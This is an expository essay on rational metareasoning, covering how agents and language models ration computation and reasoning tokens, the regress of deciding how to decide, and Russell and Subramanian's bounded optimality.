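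In one test, the agent chose among two to five options with unknown success rates. After subtracting the penalty for computation, the learned policy scored 0.6535, against 0.6596 for the optimal policy and 0.60 for the myopic rule. A policy that ran every permitted simulation scored only 0.20. In a planning task, the agent could accept a penalty to reveal rewards along the branches of a tree. The optimal policy was impractical to calculate for trees more than three steps deep, because it would have taken well over six hours. On the trees small enough to compare, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the optimum.

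In a simpler test with only one question to deliberate about, Callaway and colleagues also measured how the true value of a computation depends on the penalty for computing. Perfect information explained most of that value when the penalty was low, and the myopic estimate explained all of it when the penalty was high. This makes sense because the myopic estimate treats the next computation as the last, which is correct when the penalty is so high that the agent can do only one more.

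Choosing which computation to run also takes time, and Callaway and colleagues include that time in a version of the tornado problem with a 24-hour limit and 10 or 30 cities. Selecting the next simulation took a few milliseconds, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Under these conditions, the learned policy did better than spreading simulations evenly over the cities. Training happened beforehand and did not count against the 24 hours, so the method suits agents that face the same kind of problem many times.

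### How language models ration their reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation, so the length of the chain measures how much the model deliberates. These models do not usually calculate the value of writing another token, but researchers can test whether they use tokens as they would if they made that calculation.

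*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) presents such a test in the form of an exam. A model sees 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions at once, each with its point value, and has one budget of reasoning tokens for all of them. The prompt says that the goal is to maximize the total score. The model may answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them. When it finishes or the budget runs out, it gives its final answers in a separate step that does not count against the budget.

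Fan and colleagues built 50 exams of each length and gave them to seven models: two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4. They varied the order of the questions and the points, and measured effort on each question by counting the tokens between its label and the next in the model's reasoning. The table gives correlations averaged over the seven models. The correlation for position controls for difficulty, and the correlation for difficulty controls for position.

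| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Order of work and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly worked through the exam in order, used fewer tokens on later questions, and gave almost no weight to points. They used more tokens on harder questions, but this effect faded as the exam got longer. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models react to difficulty while working on a question and do not plan for it.

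As a result, the models never reached many of the questions. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in a five-question exam but only 40% in a twenty-question exam. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions in a ten-question exam and 4.7 in a twenty-question exam.

Skipping questions can be sensible when tokens are limited, provided the model skips the right ones. To check this, Fan and colleagues had each model answer every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then ranked the questions by points per token, giving wrong answers zero points. In ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions a model chose to work on overlapped 59% with the highest-ranked ones, exactly what chance would produce, and 76% with the first ones in the exam. The models also used 32% of their tokens on questions they had got wrong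 when answering them separately.

Telling the models to plan their effort increased the share of questions they covered, from 40% to 54% for the smaller models in twenty-question exams. But the smaller models still worked mostly in the order of the exam, and the correlation between their effort and the points available fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that they could skip questions had a weaker effect on coverage, and a hint to recheck answers had no effect or did slight harm.

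The order of the questions could lower the stronger models' scores. When the easy questions carried the most points and came first, working from the top was close to the best strategy. When the same questions were listed hardest first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to start at the top, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. Most of the smaller models scored about the same in both orders.

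A simple baseline splits the budget equally and has the model answer each question in a separate prompt. Compared with this baseline, models sharing one budget across the exam scored 2.6 points higher on average in five-question exams but 5.0 points lower in twenty-question exams, where all seven models did worse. Some of that loss may come from interference between questions in the same prompt, which separate prompts remove. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on predicting the output of computer code, where the models worked through the questions almost exactly in exam order.

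In the metalevel problem, an agent with a shared token budget must weigh using a token on one question against what it could contribute to another, just as a Go program must weigh a simulation now against its value at a later move. The models behave much as one would expect if they ignored this trade-off and worked on each question as though it were the only one. But Fan and colleagues did not test models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and their count of tokens per question is approximate, so the result may not hold for every current system.

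### Training a model to spend less

Training can put a price on tokens directly. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, reward a chain of thought z for a question x with correct answer y by

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · (length of z)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The first two terms measure how much the chain of thought raises the log probability of the correct answer, and the last charges γ for every token. For each training question, the model writes four chains, and training continues on those that score above average. The reward uses the correct answer, so it measures how much a chain turned out to help. The model then has to learn to predict this from the question alone.

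Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained with a penalty for each token, used 23% and 32% fewer tokens on science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions than the same models after similar training that rewarded only correct answers. They also scored slightly higher. To test whether the models had learned to reason less on easier questions, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that the base model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. The standard instruction-trained versions of both models used almost as many tokens on the easy questions as on the hard ones (221 and 222 for the smaller model). The smaller model trained with the penalty used 72 on the easy questions and 145 on the hard ones.

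For the larger model, however, the token penalty shortened the reasoning chains without making their length depend more on difficulty. The model used 36% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, whether it was trained with the penalty or only for correct answers. On a broader exam outside the training data, it scored somewhat lower with the penalty, although the confidence intervals overlap.

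In another method, the model first chooses how long to think. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (August 2026) train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to start each response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. The maximum reward for a correct answer is 1.3, 1.2 or 1.0 respectively. The first two rewards shrink with every token, so NoThink gives the highest reward for answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short up to about 3,000, and Long beyond that. During training, an answer that runs past the limit for its mode counts as wrong.

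On a standard set of 500 competition problems, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens on average (2,811 instead of 4,796), and its accuracy was 0.782 instead of 0.796. It chose NoThink mostly for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest, although it never saw the difficulty labels. It used 76% fewer tokens on easy school problems but only 12% fewer on much harder competition problems, where nearly every question needs long reasoning.

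An earlier version with two modes failed on the number puzzle Countdown because the model came to choose the same mode every time. Kassenaar and colleagues explain that correct solutions were short at every level of difficulty, and that more tokens did not help with the remaining problems. Extra computation therefore had about the same value on every problem, so the model could not learn when to choose each mode.

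Both methods weigh token use separately for each question. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the shared-budget problem. The model receives three questions and must answer them in order. Before each one, it predicts how many tokens it will need or decides to skip the question. It earns a point in training only if the answer is correct and the prediction was in the right range. With 512 tokens and the hardest questions first, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. The trained model saved more tokens for later questions than the untrained one, which used most of them on the early questions.

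Not all of this improvement comes from better rationing. The trained model also scored about twice as high when the easiest questions came first (1.08 instead of 0.55), and training only for correct answers, without cost predictions, reached 0.68 on the hardest-first exams. Still, Zhao and colleagues show that a small model can learn to hold tokens back, at least for three questions in a fixed order. The front-loading that Fan and colleagues found therefore more likely reflects how models are usually trained than a limit on what they can learn.

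### A separate controller

Systems that work on a problem for hundreds of steps have larger choices to make, such as whether to repair a flawed proof, check it again or start afresh. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, September 2026), by researchers at Meta, describes an agent that handles these choices separately from the work itself. A controller updates a short summary of progress, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the budget it would use, given how much remains, and sends the chosen task to one or more workers. The controller and the workers are calls to the same language model, and all count against one budget.

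The agent judges which computation is worth doing by prompting a language model for its opinion, without calculating the value of computation. Dahal and colleagues compare this agent with a simpler one that has the same workers but chooses each step in a single call that includes the full history. They tested both with three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) on four benchmarks. At the largest budgets, the agent with the separate controller scored higher in all twelve comparisons, and its average lead on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. In a test of rebuilding programs from their documentation and behaviour, it scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5, against 63.7% for the simpler agent and 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

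The simpler agent often stopped early. With GPT-5.5 it used about 18% of its 1,200 calls in the program-rebuilding test, so the two agents did very different amounts of work despite having equal allowances. Stopping early does not fully explain the difference in results, because with Opus 4.8 the simpler agent doubled its calls as the budget grew but gained less than three points. However, the other agent's design changes the summary, the stages of control and the access to memory together, and the experiments do not show which matters.

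More checking sometimes made answers worse. On chess problems, the agent with the controller did worse than the simpler one, and a preliminary look at the records suggests that it abandoned correct answers after checking them further. In the formal model, extra checking cannot make answers worse on average, because an agent with consistent beliefs loses nothing from another result except the resources used to get it. A language model has no such guarantee, so another check can have negative value even if it uses no resources.

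The controller also uses calls that the workers could have made. With Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the program-rebuilding score was 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. With 1,200 calls, the score was higher with the controller, at 67.2% compared with 65.3%.

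## What stops the regress of deciding how to decide?

A designer could give Dahal and colleagues' agent a second controller to decide how much controlling is worthwhile, but it would also use part of the budget. Any method that weighs the resources that thinking uses has this difficulty, because the weighing is also thinking.

Philosophers discussed a version of the problem before economists did. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacks the view, which Ryle calls the intellectualist legend, that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning guides it. That planning would also need intelligent planning to guide it, and so on without end. Ryle asks whether a hero "must first reflect how best to reflect how to act", in a passage that Gratton (1997) uses to illustrate regress arguments.

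The version that troubles economists adds the cost of thinking:

1. An agent chooses rationally only if it picks the best option, counting the cost of finding it.
2. Finding the best option takes deliberation, and deliberation is costly.
3. So the agent also has to choose how to deliberate, and for how long.
4. The agent's choice is rational only if its choice of how to deliberate was rational too.
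5. The same holds for the choice of how to deliberate, and for every choice above it.
6. No bounded agent can complete an endless series of deliberations.
7. So no bounded agent ever chooses rationally.

Rational metareasoning can explain a poor chess move as the result of a good decision about how long to think, but the regress argument threatens that explanation. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks why an agent that chooses its actions imperfectly, because choosing better takes more computation, should choose its decision procedures perfectly. If it can't choose those perfectly either, it is hard to see what it optimizes.

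### Stopping after one step

The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard sets of axioms, suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1975 the economist Sidney Winter doubted that an optimization could account for the resources it uses without running into the logical problems of self-reference. Conlisk (1996) quotes both remarks in *Why Bounded Rationality?* but found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail: Lipman's, one by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser, and *Deciding How to Decide* by the philosopher Holly Smith (1991).

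Conlisk writes P for the original problem and F for the operation of adding the cost of solving a problem to the problem itself. In P, the agent chooses X to make a payoff Π(X) as large as possible. In F(P), it chooses an amount of deliberation T to maximize

E[Π(X(T))] − C·T

where C is the cost of a unit of deliberation and X(T) is the choice that results. With no deliberation, X(T) is a rule of thumb, and it tends towards the best choice as T grows. F(F(P)) then asks how much effort to spend on finding the right T. Conlisk sees no reason to expect this series to settle down, or to expect its limit to describe a problem that anyone faces. The practical advice is to study P and F(P) and ignore the rest.

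A small example shows why this is often sensible. Suppose the expected loss from an imperfect choice is 100/(1 + T) after T hours of thought, and each hour adds 1 to the total loss. The total is lowest at nine hours, when it is 19, compared with 100 for not thinking at all. It is 21.7 at five hours and 21.3 at fifteen. For an agent whose guess falls anywhere in that range, knowing the exact best T would reduce the loss by less than 3, whereas thinking for nine hours instead of none reduces it by 81.

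The stakes do not always shrink like this. The exhaustive chess program gets T badly wrong and loses every game on time. Conlisk admits that an agent unable to solve P has no obvious way to solve F(P), which is often harder. The agent could learn the best T by trial and error, but only if it faces a long series of problems that all need the same effort and its learning converges. Learning, rather than optimization, would then end the regress. Conlisk's advice keeps the loss small in ordinary cases, but the agent's choice of T remains a guess or a habit. The economist Leif Johansen, whom Conlisk also quotes, accepted in 1977 that at some point "a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds".

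### A firm that optimizes its optimizing

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) draws the stronger conclusion that optimizing is sometimes positively irrational. Mongin does not think an endless series is a fault in itself. Game theorists assume that every player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever. This assumption is harmless because they can define it without mentioning infinity. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if, from some level on, the decision principle keeps recommending the same decision, and vicious otherwise.

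Mongin's example simplifies a framework from his earlier work with Walliser. A firm employs programmers to work out the best output for each wage rate, and pays them the same wage as its other workers. Rules that distinguish more cases cost more to program. The figures below, invented for illustration, show profit after programming costs. When the wage is low, the flexible rule costs 10 to program and a fixed rule costs 2. Both costs double when the wage is high.

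| Rule | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible: large output if the wage is low, small if it is high | 100 − 10 = 90 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Always large | 100 − 2 = 98 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Always small | 60 − 2 = 58 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

If programming were free, the flexible rule would be best. Once the firm counts the cost, it does better with "always large" when the wage is low and "always small" when the wage is high. But picking a fixed rule according to the wage is itself a flexible rule, one level up, with a cost the firm has not yet counted. When the firm counts that cost, a fixed choice is again better, and the same happens at every level. Mongin shows that if more discriminating rules cost more at every level, the series never settles, unless the same output is best at every wage.

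Mongin calls a principle reflectively coherent, in a given application, if the agent reaches the same conclusions when it also applies the principle to its own way of applying it. Optimization fails this test in the firm's case. Mongin argues that an economist who defends optimization by saying that real people reason at only a few levels must either concede that the agents may not really be optimizing or claim that they optimize at the higher levels without knowing it. The second option requires assumptions about costs at those levels, which brings the regress back into the theory.

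Other principles pass self-evaluation easily. A firm could optimize up to some level and, above that, always keep the rule from the level below. Mongin grants that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. Like the agent that always picks the option that changes least, the firm passes because it hardly examines its own rules.

The example is also weaker evidence against optimization than it looks. In the table, only the procedure changes from level to level, while the firm's output is always large when the wage is low and small when it is high. Mongin mentions convergence of the first-level decisions as another possible test but finds it less plausible. The firm also knows the wage when it chooses its rule, so flexibility is worth nothing to it. If it had to choose before learning the wage, and both wages were equally likely, the flexible rule would earn 60 on average and either fixed rule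 52. This favours judging a rule over all the situations it will be used in, as bounded optimality does with programs. Mongin claims only that his argument works if the burden of proof lies with those who equate optimizing with being rational, not that it is an impossibility theorem.

### A complete list of options

Lipman treats the regress as a problem for the theorist describing the agent, rather than for the agent. Suppose an agent can take $100 or a mystery prize. The prize is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see the number, so a perfect reasoner would know which to take. Lipman models a bounded agent as uncertain whether the number is prime. The agent considers both answers possible, although one is logically impossible, and can rule that one out by computing.

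The theorist builds up the agent's options in stages. At the start it can take either prize. The next stage adds ways of testing whether the number is prime before choosing. The agent may not know how long these tests take or whether its calculator can run them, so a further stage adds ways of finding out, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each set of options brings uncertainty about those options, and each kind of uncertainty brings options for reducing it. If U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D gives the options available to an agent with that uncertainty, Lipman wants a set for which

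O = D(U(O))

The regress stops at a fixed point, which is a set that contains every way the agent could improve its view of that set, so there is no further level to add.

The finite stages are not enough in general. A procedure could run a computation from stage one, then one from stage two, and so on without limit. It belongs to no finite stage, so it is missing even from a list that combines them all. Lipman therefore adds a stage after all the finite ones, and more stages after that, numbering them with ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. The number of possible histories of any one procedure is bounded, so the number of stages it can draw on is bounded too. A long enough series therefore reaches a point where every procedure that draws on the earlier stages is already on the list.

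The proof requires a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, because otherwise the new computations would always outnumber the things the agent was uncertain about. The ordinary endless series of stages is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and resolves finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and if there is a maximum number of steps. A digital computer with a deadline seems to meet these conditions, so the stages beyond that series matter less for machines than for the general theorem.

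Lipman thinks that once the list of options is complete, the theorist must assume that the agent picks the option it perceives as best, since nothing else would explain its choice. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because an economist can describe a limited agent as optimizing without assuming that it is perfectly rational at some higher level.

Lipman's solution relies on a very weak notion of optimizing. An agent that believes no 500-digit number is prime, and takes the mystery prize without checking, counts as choosing optimally. Lipman proves that a fixed point exists but gives no method for constructing the one that fits a particular agent, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given. He says that a complete model would also derive those perceptions from the facts, which would be hard because they depend on how the problem is presented. For example, an agent with a list of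 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is better than the first, but may well use the worse one if the better one is in row 20,000.

Lipman also points out that no procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself. So the agent always acts on a procedure it has not fully checked, and the theorem does not specify when to stop checking.

### Permission to stop

Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, takes the position of an agent that is unsure which decision rule is correct and also unsure which rule to use for choosing among rules. Harris's advice is "when forced, do your best", and every decision is forced, because at each moment the agent must either decide or continue to deliberate. The advice also applies to the problem of the time and effort that thinking takes.

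On this view, deliberating further is one more option, which the agent compares with acting as best it can at that moment. It does not first have to justify stopping at every higher level. A natural criterion is that an agent may act once no further deliberation it knows of is clearly better than acting. A bounded agent can meet this criterion, which is much weaker than requiring proof that it is stopping at the best moment.

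A careless agent can also meet the criterion. The myopic agent in the simulation example was right to stop by its own assessment, although a longer plan would have done better. Whether the criterion excuses this agent depends on what "knows of" covers. The agent stopped too soon if it could easily have considered longer plans, but otherwise there is little more to demand of it.

### When good thinking leads to a bad act

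An agent can stop deliberating at the right time and still act badly. Thorstad's traveller, for example, chose a sensible method and ended up with a poor hotel room. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight accepted such cases, writing that when thinking is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* treats this as a paradox. Thorstad wants an account that says it is never rational to act irrationally and explains why people are tempted to think otherwise. He examines two common answers and asks whether they also stop the regress.

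The *way of weakening* lowers the standard from the best option to one that is good enough. For example, spending half an hour comparing vinegars in a shop seems excessive when any decent bottle will do. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that choosing a good enough option is right in general. Jon Elster applies this to the regress, saying that at some level the agent should decide to stop deliberating and act.

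Thorstad objects that this permits too much. One of Slote's examples is a seller who asks a satisfactory price for a house, although a higher one would bring no delay or added risk. If so, the seller is turning down free money. People also tend to change their minds when someone points out a mistake of this kind, which would be odd if the choice had been rational. In another case, a mother who is busy with work and bills takes a loan she cannot repay, and her family loses its home. She reasonably gave her attention to more urgent problems, but Thorstad thinks her family can still blame her for the loan.

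An agent that stops deliberating has no guarantee of doing well enough. Satisficing still requires deliberation, because the agent has to set an aspiration level and decide where to look first. Elster's advice works better for an agent whose quick choices have gone well in the past. That record is evidence that the agent can safely keep its habit of stopping early, but not that it can lower its standards in general.

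The *way of indirection* is the view, common since Simon, that an act is rational if a rational procedure produced it. Theorists can extend this to the regress by treating the choices at every lower level as rational if they follow from a rational choice at the highest level. If the best option on Lipman's complete list is to satisfice, then satisficing is rational, and so is booking whatever room it selects.

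Thorstad's main objection to indirection uses a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. They seem to sense the risk of error, since they take longer and feel less sure than on versions without a tempting wrong answer, yet they don't correct themselves. Overriding every quick answer would waste much effort, so even good monitoring misses some mistakes. Thorstad concludes that the monitoring may be rational here while the reasoning and the answer are not, whereas a defender of indirection has to call all three rational.

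The objection depends on the claim that the monitoring was rational. Checking the sum takes a few seconds, and someone could reasonably say that a good monitor would have triggered the check. But the general point holds without this puzzle. Any monitor that saves effort will sometimes fail to stop bad reasoning, and it is strange to call that reasoning good because stopping it would have taken too much effort.

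### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own proposal, the *way of level separation*, is to judge acts, procedures, and choices of procedure separately, each by its own results. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility. A procedure is rational if no other procedure has higher expected utility, after accounting for the time and effort spent thinking. The same test applies to the choice of a procedure. The standard at every level is to maximize expected utility, although the best procedure may not involve maximizing or calculating anything. Thorstad adds that theorists should usually give procedures at least as much attention as acts.

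Suppose that comparing every hotel would take time worth $30 to the traveller and, on average, lead to a room worth $20 more to them. Booking the first acceptable room is then the better procedure. If the traveller follows it and misses a room worth $60 more, the booking was irrational even though the procedure was rational. Knight was right that people should sometimes think in ways that lead to irrational acts, but this doesn't make any one thing both rational and irrational, because the procedure and the booking are judged separately.

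Rejecting premise 4, that a choice is rational only if the choice of how to deliberate was rational too, also breaks the regress. A booking can be the best one however the traveller arrived at it. Thorstad thinks people face decision problems only at levels where they have real options, which may be just the first few. At the twelfth level, the best solution may well be to do nothing. People also seem to handle much of the monitoring of their own thinking through feelings of confidence or unease, which need no further reasoning.

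One drawback of the proposal is that an agent can act rationally by luck. If someone guesses "181 and 457" when asked to factor 82,717, no answer could be better. Thorstad can criticize the guessing, but the act meets his standard if its expected utility is calculated using the arithmetic facts. If expected utility depends instead on what the guesser believes, the ideal act differs much less from the achievable one.

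Level separation also leaves open what the agent should do when its verdicts on the act and the procedure differ. Suppose a heuristic fails once in twenty uses, each mistake reduces utility by 10, and checking reduces it by 1 every time. Mistakes then reduce utility by only 0.5 per use on average, so the agent should not check. After a mistake, it should judge the act to have been bad but keep the heuristic. An agent that replaced its procedure after every bad act would soon discard its best ones. When deciding on a rewrite, the agent should go by the verdict on the procedure and treat a bad act only as evidence of how often the procedure fails.

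### Self-effacing theories

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if people would do better, by the theory's own standards, not to believe it. In an example he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him, so taking the drug was rational, although his actions under its influence are not. Parfit denies that a theory is false merely because it is self-effacing.

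David Gauthier disagrees about what such cases show. According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2022), Gauthier holds that the correct theory of rationality is the one that best advances the aim of rationality when people obey it, so a theory that people do better to disobey cannot be correct. His position resembles the way of indirection because he judges a theory by the results of following it. Parfit, who holds that a rational choice can lead to acts that are still irrational, is closer to Thorstad.

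The reasons for giving up a rule differ, however. The man in the robbery gains because someone else can see what he is like, and a faster mind would not help him. The traveller gains by saving effort, and would compare every hotel if doing so took no effort. So if a rule is self-effacing only because it takes too much computation, an agent has less reason to abandon it the faster it can compute.

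An agent can also hand over only part of its decision-making. Someone who follows a simple budgeting rule and reviews it every year no longer calculates the expected utility of each purchase, but still uses expected utility to judge the rule. This agent would approve of a successor that used the same rule and review. Someone who also stopped judging the rule by expected utility would have no grounds for noticing that it had stopped working. The man in the robbery avoids that danger only because the drug wears off.

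### Plans that stay closed

An agent that stops deliberating can always start again. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that people with limited time need plans that resist reconsideration, since a plan saves no effort if they reopen it at every step. Philosophy Talk's *How Do Decisions Ever Get Made?* objects that it is less clear why anyone should feel committed to a choice made by a quick rule of thumb than to one made by weighing all the reasons and finding the best option.

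An agent can have good reason to leave a plan alone without having found the best one, and this is part of what stops the regress. Suppose an agent stopped deliberating because more thought was not worth the time and effort. If nothing has changed a minute later, more thought is still not worth it, and starting again would be as wasteful as continuing. New information, extra time or a better method can change this. That the original rule was rough is a reason to reconsider only if the agent would now use a less rough one.

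But an agent that keeps checking whether something important has changed spends the effort that its plan was meant to save. When an agent doesn't reconsider a plan, Bratman therefore often judges this by whether the agent's habits are reasonable. A traveller who has booked a hotel can ignore advertisements for other hotels and still respond to news that the conference has moved. Ignoring the advertisements is rational even if one of them was for a much better room and the traveller stays in the worse hotel. But such habits don't justify sticking to a plan that the agent has already found to be bad. Once the traveller has read the advertisement and seen that switching is free, the habit can't save any more effort.

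### What an agent may take for granted

An agent that judges its own procedure has to begin with something it has not judged. Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that, for agents unsure which norms are correct, at least one norm must apply whatever they believe about norms. Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle, roughly that agents should act on their own best judgement of what they ought to do. An agent that demanded a further reason for acting on its best judgement could not act on that reason either.

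An agent also needs a way of reaching a judgement, and it starts with the procedure it already has. It can use that procedure to evaluate a replacement without assuming that the procedure should be kept. It can also limit the effort it puts into the evaluation. In the simulation example, replacing the myopic rule with the better plan gains 0.0067 per choice. If working this out loses the agent 1 in the same units, the evaluation is worthwhile only for an agent that expects more than 150 such choices. The agent does not know the gain in advance, so it has to use a rough estimate to decide whether to evaluate the replacement. It can revise the estimate later, but it can't put off acting until it has justified every estimate.

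An agent should not treat its own approval of a procedure as proof that the procedure is good, because a short-sighted review can miss the fault in a rule that is also short-sighted. A record of the rule's results might reveal the fault. In Hay and colleagues' trial games of Go, a loss was evidence against a threshold even if the program's own estimates favoured that threshold.

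## Can the program be judged instead of the act?

A designer can judge a whole program the way Hay and colleagues judged their Go threshold, by its average performance in the situations it will encounter. Horvitz called this idea *bounded optimality* in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian defined it exactly in 1995.

The definition starts with a machine M and the set L of all programs that M can run. In each time step, the machine runs the program a little further, updates its memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing while the computation continues. Running a program l on M therefore fixes a policy. In an environment E, that policy leads to some history of events, and the designer's utility function gives the history a number, U(l, E). A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face assigns each one a probability p(E). The value of the program is then

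V(l) = Σ p(E) · U(l, E)

where the sum runs over the environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L has a higher value.

Bounded optimality therefore compares only feasible policies, and some program always meets the standard because L is finite. L can still be enormous. Russell and Subramanian count 2^(2²⁶) possible programs for the eight-megabyte chess computer, a number with about twenty million digits.

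A program's value also reflects the time it spends managing its own thinking. A chess program with five levels of control has less time to examine moves, and if the extra levels are not worth that time, it wins fewer games. So the designer can compare two programs by their results without first answering the regress argument.

### How the best program depends on the cost of time

Russell and Subramanian apply the definition to a simple machine that runs a fixed sequence of procedures. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has finished. The table uses the three procedures from the discussion of anytime algorithms, which reach qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in 2, 5 and 7 seconds.

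| Program | Deadline at 10 s | Each second costs 0.05 | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| r₁, then r₂ | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

With a known deadline, a best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty per second, it is the procedure with the highest quality minus time penalty. In both cases r₃ is best. When there is no deadline, running r₁ before r₂ only adds to the penalty, because the machine always completes the sequence and uses the better answer.

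An uncertain deadline changes the result. There is a 70% chance that it arrives before r₃ finishes, so r₃ now does worse than r₂. Running r₁ before r₂ helps if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, when the machine would otherwise have no answer, but it delays r₂ by two seconds, which hurts if the deadline falls between 5 and 7. Here the two effects cancel exactly, so r₂ alone and r₁ followed by r₂ are both bounded-optimal.

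For this machine, the designer can find the best program efficiently. Each procedure in a sequence adds its improvement in quality, multiplied by the probability that the deadline has not yet arrived when it finishes. For r₁ followed by r₂, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25. Russell and Subramanian prove that some best sequence runs its procedures in order of rising quality. Their algorithm fills in a table with the highest value for each last procedure and finishing time, so it doesn't have to check every sequence.

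### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian tested the method in a simulation of a machine that reads postal codes and sends letters to bins. Letters arrive at varying intervals, and the machine must finish with each one before the next arrives. It can choose from 40 neural networks, which take between 1 and 40 seconds, with accuracy rising with running time t as 1 − e^(−0.9t). If no network has finished when the next letter is due, the machine sends the current letter to a reject bin.

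The simulation compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which pick the network that finishes in time for 50% or 90% of the letters. The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% ahead without extra hardware. The 90% rule did badly when letters came about every three seconds or more often, and the 50% rule fell far behind when they came more than five seconds apart on average.

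The sequence's lead also grew as the intervals became less regular. A quick network gives the machine a usable answer if the next letter comes early, and a slower one can improve it if there is time. The figures depend on the assumed accuracy curve, though, and the postal machine on which Russell and Subramanian based the simulation used only one network.

In practice, a designer has to learn how good each network is. In Russell and Subramanian's method, a learning algorithm produces one procedure for each running time and estimates its quality from practice. The method doesn't require any of these procedures to be correct. With high probability, the loss from errors in the procedures (ε) and in their estimated qualities (δ) is at most ε + 2δ. The amount of practice required grows only polynomially as the designer asks for smaller errors.

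The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the designer overrates r₃ at 0.85 but knows the other two qualities exactly. With the deadline spread over ten seconds, r₃ now appears to be worth 0.255, so the designer prefers it to r₂. The bound is 0.30, but the actual loss is only 0.04.

### Allowing for a faster machine

A small change in hardware can change which program is best, so results about exact optimality may not carry over to another machine. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem when they compare ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same with *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

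V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program does at least as well as any rival in sufficiently complex environments if it runs on a machine faster by a fixed factor. The definition uses a faster machine instead of giving the program k times longer because these programs control their own running time and trade it against quality.

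An algorithm that is optimal in the ordinary sense, up to a constant factor, is also asymptotically bounded-optimal when the task is to find a correct answer as soon as possible. The doubling construction extends this result to deadlines and penalties for delay. If its component programs are asymptotically bounded-optimal for fixed deadlines, the whole program is asymptotically bounded-optimal however utility depends on time, provided it has a suitable signal for when to stop. In the mail simulation, the doubling program on a machine four times as fast had higher throughput and accuracy than the best sequence on the original machine at every arrival rate.

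Designers can depend less on the details of the hardware, but k can be large. A program that needs a machine a thousand times faster to match its rivals could still meet the definition. Such a program could also fail the self-evaluation test. For example, an agent on the original machine that knew its deadline would fall somewhere in a ten-second range would replace the doubling sequence with r₁ followed by r₂.

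### Would a bounded-optimal program rewrite itself?

An exactly bounded-optimal program has no such reason to change at the start. Suppose the best program l could do better by turning itself into l′ after some event. Then a program that behaved like l until the event and like l′ afterwards would have a higher value than l. If the machine can run this combined program, it was already a candidate, so l was not the best.

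Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, argue that Russell and Subramanian's definition already covers programs that modify themselves. In their own definition, a program outputs at each step an action and the program that will run at the next step. The value of the initial program includes the utility from all its successors. The best initial program therefore makes the best choices of actions and successors that the limits on time and memory allow.

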